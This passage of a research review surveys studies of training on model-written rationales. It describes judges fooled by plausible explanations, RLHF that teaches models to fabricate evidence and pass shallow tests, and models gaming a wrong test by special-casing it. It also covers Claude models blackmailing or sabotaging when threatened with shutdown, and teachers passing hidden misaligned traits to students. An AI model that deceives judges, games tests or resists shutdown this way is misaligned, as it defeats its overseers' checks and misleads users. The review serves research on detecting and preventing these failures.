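The filter cuts the share of wrong rationales from 40% to 18.6%, but it raises the share that are both wrong and convincing from 10% to 13.6%. The last column assumes that a student learns to write the approved mixture and that the same judge filters its output. After this second filtering, about 95% of the remaining errors are convincing, compared with 25% at the start. Further rounds would barely help, because this judge can't distinguish convincing errors from right rationales, so there are still six right rationales for each convincing error.

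Like the correctness filter, filtering by approval only changes the proportions of the kinds of rationale the teacher already writes. Any kind that the judge approves more often than average, here 59%, becomes more common, whether or not it is right. Reinforcement learning can do more than change proportions, because the model keeps generating new text and training reinforces whatever the judge approves. If some kind of wrong argument convinces the judge more often than right ones do, that kind can become the most common.

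### Clear traces and useful traces

*Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) found that the clearest traces in its experiments were the least useful for training.

They used questions that come with a text or a list of facts. For each question, a program built a two-step trace that gives first the type of question, then the facts needed to answer it. In one CoTemp QA example, the question is where a man worked while also employed at Haigazian University. The correct trace gives the relation "during" and the fact that he worked at a museum from 1964 to 1975. For a second training set, the program built traces with the wrong type and the wrong facts but kept the correct answer. The table gives the students' accuracy in percent.

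| Student and dataset | Answers alone | Correct traces | Incorrect traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, CoTemp QA | 60.3 | 52.9 | 63.9 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, CoTemp QA | 44.7 | 39.6 | 45.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, CoTemp QA | 82.9 | 82.0 | 79.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MARCO (web searches) | 3.4 | 26.3 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, MARCO | 33.4 | 33.7 | 28.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, bAbI (simple stories) | 97.9 | 94.4 | 95.2 |
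| Llama-3.2-1B, bAbI | 96.5 | 94.4 | 86.2 |

Training on incorrect traces beat training on correct ones in three of the seven comparisons, and training on answers alone beat training on correct traces in five. The incorrect traces may have taught students less false information than the label "incorrect" suggests, since the two small students trained on them still named the right facts 57% and 74% of the time on CoTemp QA.

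Bhambri and colleagues report that correct traces led to correct answers on only 28% of test problems. This figure appears to count the problems where both the trace and the answer were right, so it is low partly because the students often wrote incorrect traces. Their error analysis implies that when a student wrote a correct trace, it answered correctly about 95% of the time on bAbI, about half the time on CoTemp QA and only 5% to 7% of the time on MARCO. Strict scoring may explain some of the failures on MARCO, where many answers are descriptions that a student could word differently.

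The researchers also found no statistically significant link between correct traces and correct answers. But they tested this on student models trained on incorrect traces, each paired with a correct answer.

To compare clarity, the researchers added DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces on CoTemp QA that reached the right answer. GPT-4o-mini wrote a summary and an explanation of each trace. One hundred participants, in four groups of 25, each read five examples of a single type of trace and rated them on a five-point scale.

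| Type of trace | Helped me understand the conclusion | Mental demand |
|---|---|---|
| R1's reasoning | 3.31 | 4.65 |
| Summary of R1's reasoning | 4.53 | 2.87 |
| Explanation of R1's reasoning | 4.29 | 2.92 |
| Correct two-step trace | 4.86 | 2.31 |

Across all the questions, R1's traces had the lowest average rating of the four types for interpretability (3.39) and the highest for mental load (4.59). Yet they produced the most accurate student in every case except Qwen3-8B. The two-step traces were the easiest to read and produced the least accurate students. R1's traces are also much longer, which could explain both their poor ratings and their value for training.

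These ratings measure how clear a rationale is, not how persuasive it is. Participants did not have to decide whether an answer was right, so the study can't show which traces would have led them to accept a wrong one. A clear rationale can be unpersuasive because its mistakes are easy to see. Anyone who reads "4 × 6 = 25" can see the error, although the rationale that contains it could still teach a student when to multiply. A long, tangled trace may persuade a reader who has no time to check it.

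### Model judges accept more of everything

Much of the approval in current training comes from models. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, measured how explanations affect that approval. Fourteen models judged answers to questions about medical images, charts and photographs. The judges saw the image but not the correct answer. For each image, question and answer, the researchers changed only the explanation.

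The plain explanation is an ordinary justification of the answer. The second type is the reasoning that the answering model wrote with its answer. The persuasive explanations use 41 techniques. The two controls are vacuous explanations, which contain only generic remarks, and mismatched explanations, which belong to a different question. Of the 180 answers in the main set, 96 were wrong.

| Explanation | Wrong answers accepted (%) | Right answers accepted (%) | Change in criterion |
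|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 76.7 | – |
| Plain | 70.3 | 87.4 | −0.39 |
| Reasoning written with the answer | 71.4 | 88.3 | −0.45 |
| Persuasive | 70.1 | 87.4 | −0.39 |
| Vacuous | – | – | +0.08 |
| Mismatched | – | 46.0 | +0.95 |

The last column comes from signal detection theory, which separates how well a judge tells right answers from wrong ones and how willing it is to accept answers in general. If h is the share of right answers that a judge accepts and f the share of wrong ones, then

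$$d' = z(h) - z(f), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\big[z(h) + z(f)\big],$$

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. A higher d′ means better discrimination, and a lower c means that the judge accepts more readily. With the average rates for no explanation, d′ is 0.54 and c is −0.46. With plain explanations, d′ is 0.61 and c is −0.84. The judges became much more willing to accept, while their discrimination hardly changed. Averaged judge by judge, the gain in d′ was between 0.04 and 0.09 for the three plausible types of explanation and was not distinguishable from zero.

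Most of this doesn't show in overall accuracy, which fell by less than 2 points because the judges accepted more right answers as well as more wrong ones. Without explanations, a filter built from the average judge would accept about 55 wrong answers and 64 right ones from the main set. With plain explanations, it would accept about 67 wrong and 73 right, so the share of errors among accepted answers would rise only from 46% to 48%.

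The danger is greater when some answers come with better explanations than others. The average judge accepted 70% of wrong answers that had a plausible explanation, but only 46% of right answers that had a mismatched one. A student trained on that judge's approval would be rewarded more often for a wrong answer with a plausible explanation than for a right answer with a mismatched one.

Raters found the persuasive explanations more rhetorical than the plain ones, but how rhetorical a technique was did not correlate with how many wrong answers the judges accepted. The explanations were persuasive because they supported the particular answer being judged.

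The effect was weaker when the judges could answer the questions themselves. On a set of easy questions, 93.2% of which they could answer correctly, they accepted 16% of deliberately wrong answers without an explanation and 23% with a persuasive one. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, did not accept more wrong answers in the main test after reading plausible explanations, though Luna did on a separate set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to solve the problem first, reduced false acceptance on average, but the benefit varied widely, and the conservative instruction made one judge slightly worse.

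### Training on people's approval

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiment with people. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's judgements, then trains a language model to score well with it. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to two 7-billion-parameter models. One answered questions about short stories by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice, and the other wrote programs. The reward for programs was based on passing the two simplest tests, because a pilot study had found that people mostly check programs with a few simple tests.

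People then had three minutes to judge the answer to each story question and ten minutes to judge each program. Training raised their approval of the story answers by 6.0 points with one reward model and 9.4 points with another, and their approval of the programs by 14.3 points, while correctness barely rose. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, people's acceptance of the story answers rose from 41.0% to 65.1% with one reward model and from 46.7% to 70.2% with the other, and their acceptance of the programs rose by 18.3 points. The trained story model invented or cherry-picked evidence, and the trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the simple tests that people tried.

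Wen and colleagues presented this as a side effect of standard training. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll dispute that in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They read the code and found that the reward models were never given the story, so they could not reward the right answer except by chance. The model in training received only the first 482 tokens of stories that average about 5,000. By GPT-4o's estimate, 86% to 89% of these openings did not contain enough information to settle the question. The model could therefore improve its score by arguing better, but it had little way to make its answers more accurate.

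Chandna and colleagues reran one of the two story experiments with the full story available to both models. They also switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they hid most of the story again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. In the original set-up, accuracy had fallen as the reward rose. It did not fall this time, so the missing text was not the only cause of the earlier fall. They did not repeat the human study or retrain the programming model.

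The original researchers reply that they withheld the story on purpose, because people with little time can't read a long article to check every answer. On that view, the experiment still shows what happens when judges can't see the evidence, which is common for anyone approving rationales about medicine or law. It doesn't reliably show how often ordinary RLHF misleads people who can see the evidence.

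Chandna and colleagues accept that production systems have learned to mislead people, but attribute this to training on users' reactions rather than on hired annotators' judgements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives an example from April 2025, when an update made GPT-4o extremely sycophantic. The model replied "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet.

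If training penalises a model for mentioning shortcuts in its written reasoning, the model may stop mentioning them but keep taking them.

### When people rely on an explanation

People respond to explanations much as the model judges do. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 participants to predict whether a student would pass a course or whether a person's income was above a threshold. All participants saw GPT-4o's prediction, and three-quarters also read an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

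Participants followed the prediction significantly more often with a neutral explanation than without one. The somewhat persuasive version had a similar but less certain effect, and the extremely persuasive version did not make participants follow the prediction more often than the milder ones did. None of the explanations significantly changed the accuracy of their decisions. An exploratory analysis suggests this is because much of the extra reliance occurred in cases where GPT-4o was wrong. Participants also took longest to decide after the extremely persuasive explanations.

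These explanations gave people little they could check. They discussed facts already on the screen and could not establish whether the student had passed. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) cites Fok and Weld's argument that AI help improves decisions only when it makes the recommendation easier to verify. It also cites a 2024 fact-checking study by Si and colleagues, in which explanations made people faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

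Persuasion can be harmless, or even helpful, when a reader can test it against evidence. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) used the same kind of story questions as Wen and colleagues, and its judges did not see the whole story either. But two models argued for opposite answers, and a tool marked which quotations really appeared in the text. In that setting, more persuasive debaters helped judges find the truth. The opposing argument also matters. Zhang and colleagues note that judges in several studies did worse when they heard only one model, which was assigned the wrong answer half the time.

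An explanation that points to evidence can still mislead judges if the evidence is irrelevant. In a further test by Cai and colleagues, 12 judges accepted 27.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 42.5% with a plain one. When the researchers also drew a red box around the object that the wrong answer named, the rate rose to 49.7%. The object was there, but its presence had no bearing on whether the answer was right.

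### Training solutions that a weaker reader can check

Prover-verifier training aims to make solutions legible, which means that a judge or reader accepts correct ones and isn't fooled by similar-looking wrong ones. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) used school mathematics problems to train a large model, the prover, to write solutions that a much smaller model, the verifier, could check.

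For a problem x and a solution z, the verifier gives a score v(x, z) between 0 and 1. An ideal system has two properties:

- **Completeness:** for every problem, the helpful prover's solution h(x) is correct and v(x, h(x)) = 1.
- **Soundness:** for every prover s from the same family of models and every problem, if s(x) is wrong then v(x, s(x)) = 0.

The judge in the example with 1,000 rationales violates completeness by rejecting 20% of right rationales, and soundness by accepting 80% of convincing wrong ones. Real models can only approximate either property.

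To get closer to soundness, Kirchner and colleagues also trained the prover to cheat. It earned a reward for convincing solutions, which had to be correct in its helpful role and wrong in its sneaky role. After each round, they trained a fresh verifier on a balanced mixture of right and wrong solutions, including the new sneaky ones. The next sneaky prover had to make errors that this verifier would miss.

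Over the rounds, the sneaky prover took longer to find convincing errors and its errors became subtler, while the helpful prover became more accurate. Human contractors, who had 45 seconds per solution, got better at judging the helpful prover's work, although no people took part in the training. In a pilot study that the researchers consider flawed, contractors got worse at judging the sneaky prover's work.

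The researchers also tried rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. When the verifier had a thousandth of the prover's training compute, this reward could drive the prover's accuracy below 20%, and the verifier could still be fooled this way until the fourth round. A verifier with ten times as much compute resisted after the initial round, at least for the 8,000 steps they tried. A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself.

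When rewarded only for correct answers, the prover began to solve each problem in several ways and eventually wrote solutions that were largely unintelligible but still ended correctly. The contractors became slower and less accurate at judging them. Prover-verifier training kept solutions readable, but the prover's accuracy was about 60%, compared with about 80% for the prover trained on correctness alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference the legibility tax.

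### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, try to avoid the tax by splitting the job between two models. They first train a solver only for correctness. A translator then rewrites the solver's work so that a small verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. A sneaky translator sees the correct answer so that it can avoid it, and writes convincing solutions that lead to wrong answers. Because the solver is responsible for getting the answer right, completeness now requires only that the verifier accept the translation whenever its answer is correct.

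On 1,024 school mathematics problems, the solver scored 57.0% and the translated solutions 56.9%. Kim and Lee's version of ordinary prover-verifier training scored 22.3%. That gap probably overstates the benefit of splitting the job between a solver and a translator. They point out that the ordinary prover had to write a checkable solution without reasoning first, which may also have lowered its score.

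The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. Kim and Lee call this faithfulness, but the usual tests of faithfulness check whether the reasoning affects the answer, and this figure measures only whether the answers match. The translation may use different reasoning from the solver's. It can still be useful to a reader who needs to check the answer but doesn't need to know how the solver found it.

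The translator also has to present wrong answers, which make up 43% of the total here, and the reward gives it some reason to make them look better than average. It loses a flat 2 points when the verifier scores a solution below the average of its group, even when the solver is wrong. When a solution scores above average, it loses at most about 1.7 points in a group of four. Ideally the reward would push the translator to make wrong answers look wrong, but as it stands the verifier has to catch them.

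The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people find them easier to check, and they did not train a student on them. The translator writes them to support an answer it already has, and Lee and colleagues' results show that such text can be harmful as training data.

### Checkers who make mistakes

A human checker is less reliable than the ideal verifier, and Zhang and colleagues work out what completeness and soundness can mean for a human. Their reviewer asks a model for one detail at a time and accepts the claim only after enough checks have passed. The aim is to accept a true claim with probability at least 1 − γ (completeness) and a false one with probability at most δ, whatever the model writes (soundness).

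More checks help with the first target but hurt with the second. Suppose one entry in ten in a long conference schedule has a conflict. If the organiser checks 22 entries at random, the schedule passes every check only about 10% of the time. But if the organiser also mistakes 2% of sound entries for conflicts, a schedule with no conflicts passes only 64% of the time. Smaller checks can improve both figures, provided people make fewer mistakes on each one.

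The guarantee depends on the checks having a known chance of exposing an error. Checking randomly chosen entries in a schedule meets this condition, as does running an exact test on a proof written in a formal language. Asking a follow-up question about a medical rationale usually doesn't, because a model that argued convincingly for a wrong diagnosis may also answer the question convincingly. In simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a second language model reviewed the first model's answers to difficult science and general knowledge questions. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

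## Values and habits carried by the reasoning text

A rationale shows which considerations its author weighed and which options it took seriously, and a student model may learn to weigh the same things. A reviewer can confirm that every step is correct and still miss this effect on the student's behavior. In two experiments, researchers kept only training examples with good outcomes, yet the reasoning in them made one student behave better and the other worse. Students can even pick up a teacher's preferences from text unrelated to those preferences.

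### Good actions with and without ethical reasons

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, tried to stop Anthropic's Claude models from acting unethically in fictional tests. In one test, the model learns that it faces shutdown and that the person responsible is having an affair, so it could blackmail him. In the other two, it has the chance to sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option 22% of the time, averaged over the three tests.

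The researchers had Claude invent tens of thousands of similar scenarios and respond to them. They then fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses that refused the unethical option. This lowered the rate only to 15%. Selecting responses with the model that scores approval in Anthropic's RLHF was even less effective.

Next, the researchers added an instruction to the prompt when collecting responses. The best one told the model to think carefully about the role of AI agents, admit uncertainty and work openly within established rules. They again kept only refusals and deleted the instruction before training. This time the rate fell to about 3%.

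Both training sets show a model refusing, but the second includes more discussion of the reasons. In one example, the model considers altering its performance data. It notes that this would be falsification, agrees that the metric used to judge it is unfair, and looks for a proper way to object. The model's private reasoning mode was off throughout, so the student learned from explanations that a user could read.

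The instruction may also have changed what the model did besides refusing, such as reporting the problem, so the reasons may not account for the whole difference. The number of examples probably does not explain the difference, because the researchers got similar results when they repeated some of the comparisons with 8,000 transcripts in every set.

These explanations are not fully faithful, since they leave out the deleted instruction that prompted them. They were useful anyway.

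### Advice to someone else

Training on scenarios that resemble the test may fix the test result without fixing the broader problem. Kutasov and colleagues therefore built a second kind of dataset, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice. Claude drafted and revised the users' questions, answered them, and then rewrote each answer while consulting the relevant part of its constitution, the document in which Anthropic describes how Claude should behave.

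| Training data for Claude Sonnet 4 | Tokens (millions) | Unethical actions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Refusals | 30 | 15 |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning | about 29 | about 3 |
| Refusals with ethical reasoning, larger set | about 85 | about 1 |
| Advice to users | 3 | about 1 |
| Advice to users, questions not revised | – | 2 |
| Advice to users, answers not rewritten | – | 19 |

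Training on the advice worked as well as training on a dataset 28 times its size, although the advice included no examples of an AI system facing temptation. Most of the benefit disappeared without the final rewrite, so training on text about ethics isn't enough by itself. The rewrite could have improved the recommendations as well as the reasons for them, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

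The student trained on advice also showed the least misaligned behaviour in a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on scenarios like those in the tests, almost never blackmailed anyone but misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. These two models differ in many other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments with Sonnet 4. Kutasov and colleagues also say they cannot fully explain several of their results.

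### Reasons before demonstrations

Training can also present the reasons in a separate stage. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a model spec, a developer's description of how its model should behave, before fine-tuning them on example conversations. They argue that examples alone don't determine which principle the model should learn.

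In a toy experiment, two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were trained on the same conversations, in which an assistant prefers some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. Before that, one copy had been trained on documents that attributed these preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for American things. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

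Li and colleagues then tested the method on scenarios in which an email agent discovers that it may be replaced and could prevent this by doing harm. The documents explained, for instance, how fear of termination can distort judgement and why a model with limited knowledge should distrust the idea that the end justifies the means. The fine-tuning examples were simple conversations without tools. The table gives the percentage of harmful actions.

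| Training | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Neither documents nor example conversations | 68 | 54 |
| Example conversations with reasoning | 48 | 14 |
| Documents, then example conversations | 5 | 7 |

Training on documents and then on conversations without reasoning also did better than training only on conversations with reasoning. A student model can therefore learn the reasons for a behaviour from one text and the behaviour from another.

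The documents' advantage shrinks with enough fine-tuning. Li and colleagues varied the number of example conversations from 1,250 to 80,000. With enough conversations that included reasoning, Qwen3-32B did about as well without the documents as with them, and came close to zero either way. With less data, the documents let this model reach the same result with about a tenth as many conversations, not counting the 41 million tokens of documents.

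Li and colleagues compared explaining rules with making them more detailed. They wrote three specs around the same five rules. The first gave only the rules, the second explained the values behind them, and the third, as long as the second, divided them into many subrules. Both longer specs reduced harmful actions, but the explanations did more to stop the models from twisting their own rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5-32B, such reasoning fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with subrules.

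Kutasov and colleagues report a similar benefit from training Claude on documents about its constitution, combined with stories that explain why admirable AI characters act as they do. A large set of these texts lowered the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, and the benefits of constitutional training persisted through later reinforcement learning. By contrast, reinforcement learning largely erased the effects of corrupted mathematics solutions in the experiment by Misra and colleagues, but that training rewarded right answers and so worked directly against those effects.

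### Honest code with reasoning about tests

Training on reasoning text can also make behaviour worse even when every outcome in the data is good. In 2025, researchers who later wrote *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification* gave GPT-4o-mini programming problems whose visible tests included one that was wrong. Code could pass the wrong test only by treating that test's input as a special case, which the researchers counted as gaming.

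The researchers first told the model to pass the tests, even if this required special cases, or it would get no reward. It gamed the tests in 28% of its responses. The researchers sampled ten responses per problem and kept honest ones, checking many by hand, which left 146 examples. They then deleted the instruction and fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o-mini on the honest responses, including the reasoning before the code.

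After training, the student gamed the tests on new problems of the same kind significantly more often than before. When the researchers left the instruction in the training examples, the student gamed the tests less often than before training.

The reasoning helps explain the difference. Half of the traces mentioned the tests, 32% stated an intention to pass them, and 20% pointed out that one was wrong. In one example, the model had to write a function that returns the smallest of three numbers, but a test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model considered adding a condition "to work around the incorrect expectations", then wrote the correct function. Without the original instruction, the model appears to be thinking about gaming tests unprompted, and the student learns to do the same. Most traces were less suspicious than this one. In a random sample of ten, the researchers judged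 seven innocent and one borderline.

The student gamed the tests nearly as often as a second student trained only on responses that gamed them, with the instruction to do so left in. As a reader objected, this comparison makes the effect look stronger than it is, because the second student had learned to game tests when told to and may not have learned to do so without being told.

The researchers did not train a student on the code without the reasoning, so they can't say how much of the effect came from the code and how much from the reasoning. Filtering for honest responses may also have favoured problems that are hard to game, where talk of gaming rarely leads to a gamed solution. Sampling ten responses per problem reduces this bias, since at least one is often honest even when the problem is easy to game. The model that judged honesty missed two or three gamed solutions, which the researchers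 found and removed.

The result also depends on the student model. The same examples increased gaming in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already gamed tests often. For those two, the examples' honest outcomes may have mattered more than their discussion of tests. But every model ended up gaming tests more when the researchers deleted the instruction than when they kept it.

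Kutasov and colleagues also deleted an instruction and kept only good outcomes. Their instruction asked for openness and respect for rules, while this one encouraged gaming. Each student shifted toward the behavior its deleted instruction encouraged, though it never saw that instruction. A filter that checks only for correct answers can't detect this difference, or whether the teacher saw the answer.

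The later paper reverses this method by collecting responses under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then training on them as if the prompt had allowed it. This made models less likely to game tests or deceive, even when the training signal rewarded this behaviour by mistake. Kutasov and colleagues similarly found that putting a prompt to "stop at nothing" before well-behaved responses during training reduced unethical actions further.

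### Preferences from text that never mentions them

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a student model can also acquire traits from text whose meaning is unrelated to them, which they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes how, in that study, a teacher model prompted to love owls wrote sequences of numbers. A copy of the same model trained on these numbers then chose the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

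The effect also occurred when the teacher wrote code or worked solutions to mathematics problems, though its strength varied by trait. A mathematical rationale can therefore pass on a preference unrelated to mathematics. Misaligned teachers also passed on their misalignment through number sequences, even after the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

Gisler and colleagues tested whether ordinary sentences can do this when their meaning is fixed in advance. The teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, was prompted to love a certain animal and paraphrased each of 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects several times. In another condition, the sentences insulted the animal, as in "A dolphin's bloated appearance is aesthetically displeasing." A judge model removed paraphrases that changed the meaning. Each student, also GPT-4.1 nano, trained on 10,000 of the remaining paraphrases.

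The table shows how much more often students chose the animal than students of a teacher without the prompt, in percentage points.

| Teacher's favourite animal | Unrelated sentences | Sentences insulting the animal |
|---|---|---|
| Dolphin | +19.1 | +18.1 |
| Eagle | +11.1 | +12.8 |
| Owl | +3.6 (not significant) | – |
| Elephant | +2.6 | – |
| Wolf | +2.1 | – |

For dolphins and eagles, the insults made almost no difference. A second judge rejected only about 2% of the accepted paraphrases, and the researchers found nine that softened or reversed an insult. They did not have people check the paraphrases independently, so subtle differences in meaning may remain. Paraphrasing a sentence also doesn't require the teacher to endorse it, and a student trained to express the opposite opinion as its own might resist the trait more.

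### How numbers can carry a liking for cats

Prompting a teacher model to love cats slightly changes all of its predictions, including those for numbers. Suppose the prompt raises the probability of a 7 at some point in a sequence from 10% to 11%. No reader would notice this, but fine-tuning on thousands of sequences trains a student model to make the same change. If the student starts with the same parameters as the teacher, it can do so by reproducing the internal shift that the prompt caused, which also makes the student favor cats.

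Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, found evidence of such a shift. A model's activations, h, are the numbers it computes internally as it reads a text. The researchers compared two averages over many prompts x:

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{original}}(x \text{ with trait prompt}) - h_{\text{original}}(x \text{ with neutral prompt})\big],$$

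$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_{\text{trained}}(x \text{ with neutral prompt}) - h_{\text{original}}(x \text{ with neutral prompt})\big].$$

The first is the change the trait prompt makes in the original model, and the second is the change training makes in the student. The two vectors pointed in similar directions. Adding the student's vector to an untrained model's activations made that model express the trait. Undoing the trained student's change along the same vector removed more than half of the trait. When the researchers removed the teacher's vector while the teacher wrote the training data, the students acquired almost none of the trait.

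This also explains why teacher and student usually have to be related, since the same shift in numbers does not correspond to the same preference in a different model. Vectors from one model improved predictions of that model's own number sequences, but vectors from OLMo, another open model, worsened predictions of Qwen's sequences.

Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues (2025), in *Subliminal Learning Across Models*, used normal-looking text to transfer positive sentiment about subjects such as Catholicism, New York City and Ronald Reagan between model families. But Gisler and colleagues point out that this text still contained associations with its subject after filtering, so some of the transfer may have come from meaning that the filter missed.

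Training on a teacher's full set of token probabilities could make hidden transfer easier, because the student then learns directly from the shift in every probability instead of indirectly from sampled words. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) calls this a richer channel for the same reason.

### A dispute over low-rank training

Much of the evidence from open models uses low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which trains a small correction to each weight matrix instead of the whole matrix:

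$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA.$$

W₀ is the original matrix and stays fixed. The rank, r, is the inner dimension shared by the two thin matrices B and A, and it limits how complicated the correction can be. The constant α scales the correction.

In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that subliminal learning was weak at very low LoRA ranks, peaked at middle ranks and faded at high ones. It disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, a standing message at the start of each conversation. One student trained to like wolves mentioned them in 50.4% of answers with the system prompt used in training, but in only 12.9% with no system prompt. They conclude that subliminal learning is a fragile product of the training settings.

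Blank and colleagues also saw the effect only with low-rank training, but they interpret this as a clue to how the effect works, because a low-rank correction is well suited to learning a single vector.

A reply, *subliminal learning happens at every rank* (2026), attributes the pattern to the learning rate and the amount of data. Nief and colleagues had used the same learning rate for all ranks, but lower ranks need a higher one with their scaling. With the rate adjusted, low ranks acquired the trait from 10,000 examples. High ranks needed more examples, and full training needed up to a million. Repeating 10,000 examples 40 times helped less than training twice on 25,800 different ones, so variety mattered more than the number of training steps.

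The reply makes it hard to call subliminal learning a by-product of low-rank training. Developers who train all of a model's weights may still encounter it, particularly if they use large synthetic datasets. But the experiments still mostly involve animal preferences and number sequences, and the effect still depends on the system prompt.

That dependence can hide a trait without removing it. Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, built chains of models, each trained on numbers written by the one before. The original teachers named owls in every answer. Their first students did so in 55.6% of answers, the tenth generation in 21.1%, and the untrained model in none. Without the usual system prompt, the tenth generation never mentioned owls, yet its activations were still shifted towards those of the original teachers. Two of the three chains started from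 teachers chosen because much of their output passed the filter, so other chains might lose the trait faster.

### Checks for meaning and for traces of the author

Training a student from a different model family on the same text can help separate the two routes. A habit should usually transfer if it comes from the meaning of the reasons, but not if it depends on statistical traces of the author. In the test-gaming experiment, deleting the instruction increased gaming in all the students, so the meaning of the reasoning probably mattered, although all of them were OpenAI models and may be related. The effect was largest in GPT-4o-mini, the model that wrote the examples, which suggests that statistical traces contributed too.

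A person or judge model can find the first kind of influence by reading the rationale, if they check the considerations it mentions as well as the decision. They could then remove the traces that state an intention to pass the tests. One of the researchers predicted that halving the mentions of tests would reduce the effect by about 40% in GPT-4o-mini and 70% in the other models, but had not checked this experimentally.

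Reading the text does not reveal statistical traces. Gisler and colleagues' filters accepted faithful paraphrases that still carried the preference. The researchers suggest recording which model wrote the data and testing that model directly. The record should also include the prompt, because in several of these experiments the trait came from a prompt that the student never saw. Rewriting the text with an unrelated model might remove the original model's traces, but the paraphrase study shows that the rewriting model can add its own.

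Testing the student model's behaviour can also miss a trait. The students in Vo and colleagues' work seemed free of their traits when the system prompt changed. In one run described in the reply to Nief and colleagues, the probability of "cat" rose steadily for a thousand training steps before the word appeared in sampled answers. Checking the probabilities would have revealed the trait earlier, but only to someone who already knew which word to check.

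Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, propose a way to find an unknown trait from changes in the student's weights. One teacher writes datasets for several different tasks, and each dataset trains a separate copy of the same model. The skills needed vary from task to task, but the teacher's trait should change every copy in much the same way. The method therefore looks for the direction

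$$\hat{u} \propto S^{-1}\bar{\Delta},$$

where Δ̄ is the average change in the weights and S measures how much the changes vary between datasets. As an invented example, suppose the average change is 5 along a direction for programming skill and 1 along a direction for liking owls, with variances of 10 and 0.1. Dividing each average by its variance gives 0.5 for programming and 10 for owls, so the small but consistent change stands out.

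Egan and colleagues used this method to recover animal preferences without being told what to look for. When they amplified the direction it found, the model began to mention the animal in answers about other subjects. Removing the direction suppressed the preference with almost no loss of performance on the tasks. The method assumes that the trait is unrelated to the skills being taught, and it returns a direction even when the teacher has no hidden trait, so someone still has to amplify the direction and judge whether the change in behaviour reflects a trait or just a skill.
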